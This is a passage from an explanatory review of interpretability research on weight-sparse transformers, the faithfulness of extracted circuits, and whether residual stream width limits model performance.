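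Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. They are also difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Even in small models, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

A small circuit can also make a model look tidier than it is. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and a weaker effect on the third. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, saying "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81 percent of the time on a kind of prompt that the search hadn't used, while many of the extracted circuits almost always failed. The replication set unused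 nodes to zero, whereas the original work set them to their average values. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful.

This criticism applies to the method of extracting circuits and leaves open how understandable the sparse weights are. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided that method by deleting one MLP weight at a time. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. This produced reliable rules for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao's models. In a second pair of models with the same architecture, it did so for 9.6 percent in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no simple description.

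### Scarce space or easier training?

A model may perform better with a larger or divided stream because the ordinary stream was too small or because the new design is easier to train. Transformer Programs have a slot for every variable and still fail when the search gets stuck. With hyper-connections, Learned Stream Scaling improves predictions without adding storage dimensions, so the number of streams wasn't what limited those models' performance.

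The evidence from weight-sparse models is mixed. Making them wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved their predictions and made their circuits smaller. Greater width provides more storage, but it also allows more choice in which weights training keeps, so either could explain the improvement.

Residual Matrix Transformers provide the best evidence that space in the residual stream is scarce. In models the size of GPT-2 small, Mak and Flanigan increased the stream in steps from 384 to 4,096 numbers and changed nothing else. Loss fell at every step, although the number of parameters and the computation varied by less than 1 percent. The architecture's read and write operations keep the size of signals more stable in most parts of the network at the start of training. This stability can't explain much of the gain, because a Residual Matrix Transformer with a stream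 of the standard size reached a final training loss of 3.42, compared with 3.43 for an ordinary transformer.

Extra room could help mainly by making training easier. Random keys have a typical cosine of 0.29 in the standard stream and 0.125 in the largest one, so components in the largest stream interfere less at the start of training. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model with a large stream and then compress it, as Lindner and colleagues did with compiled programs. The large model was probably using the extra space if, once compressed, it did no better than a model trained with a small stream. If it kept its advantage, the space had mainly helped training.
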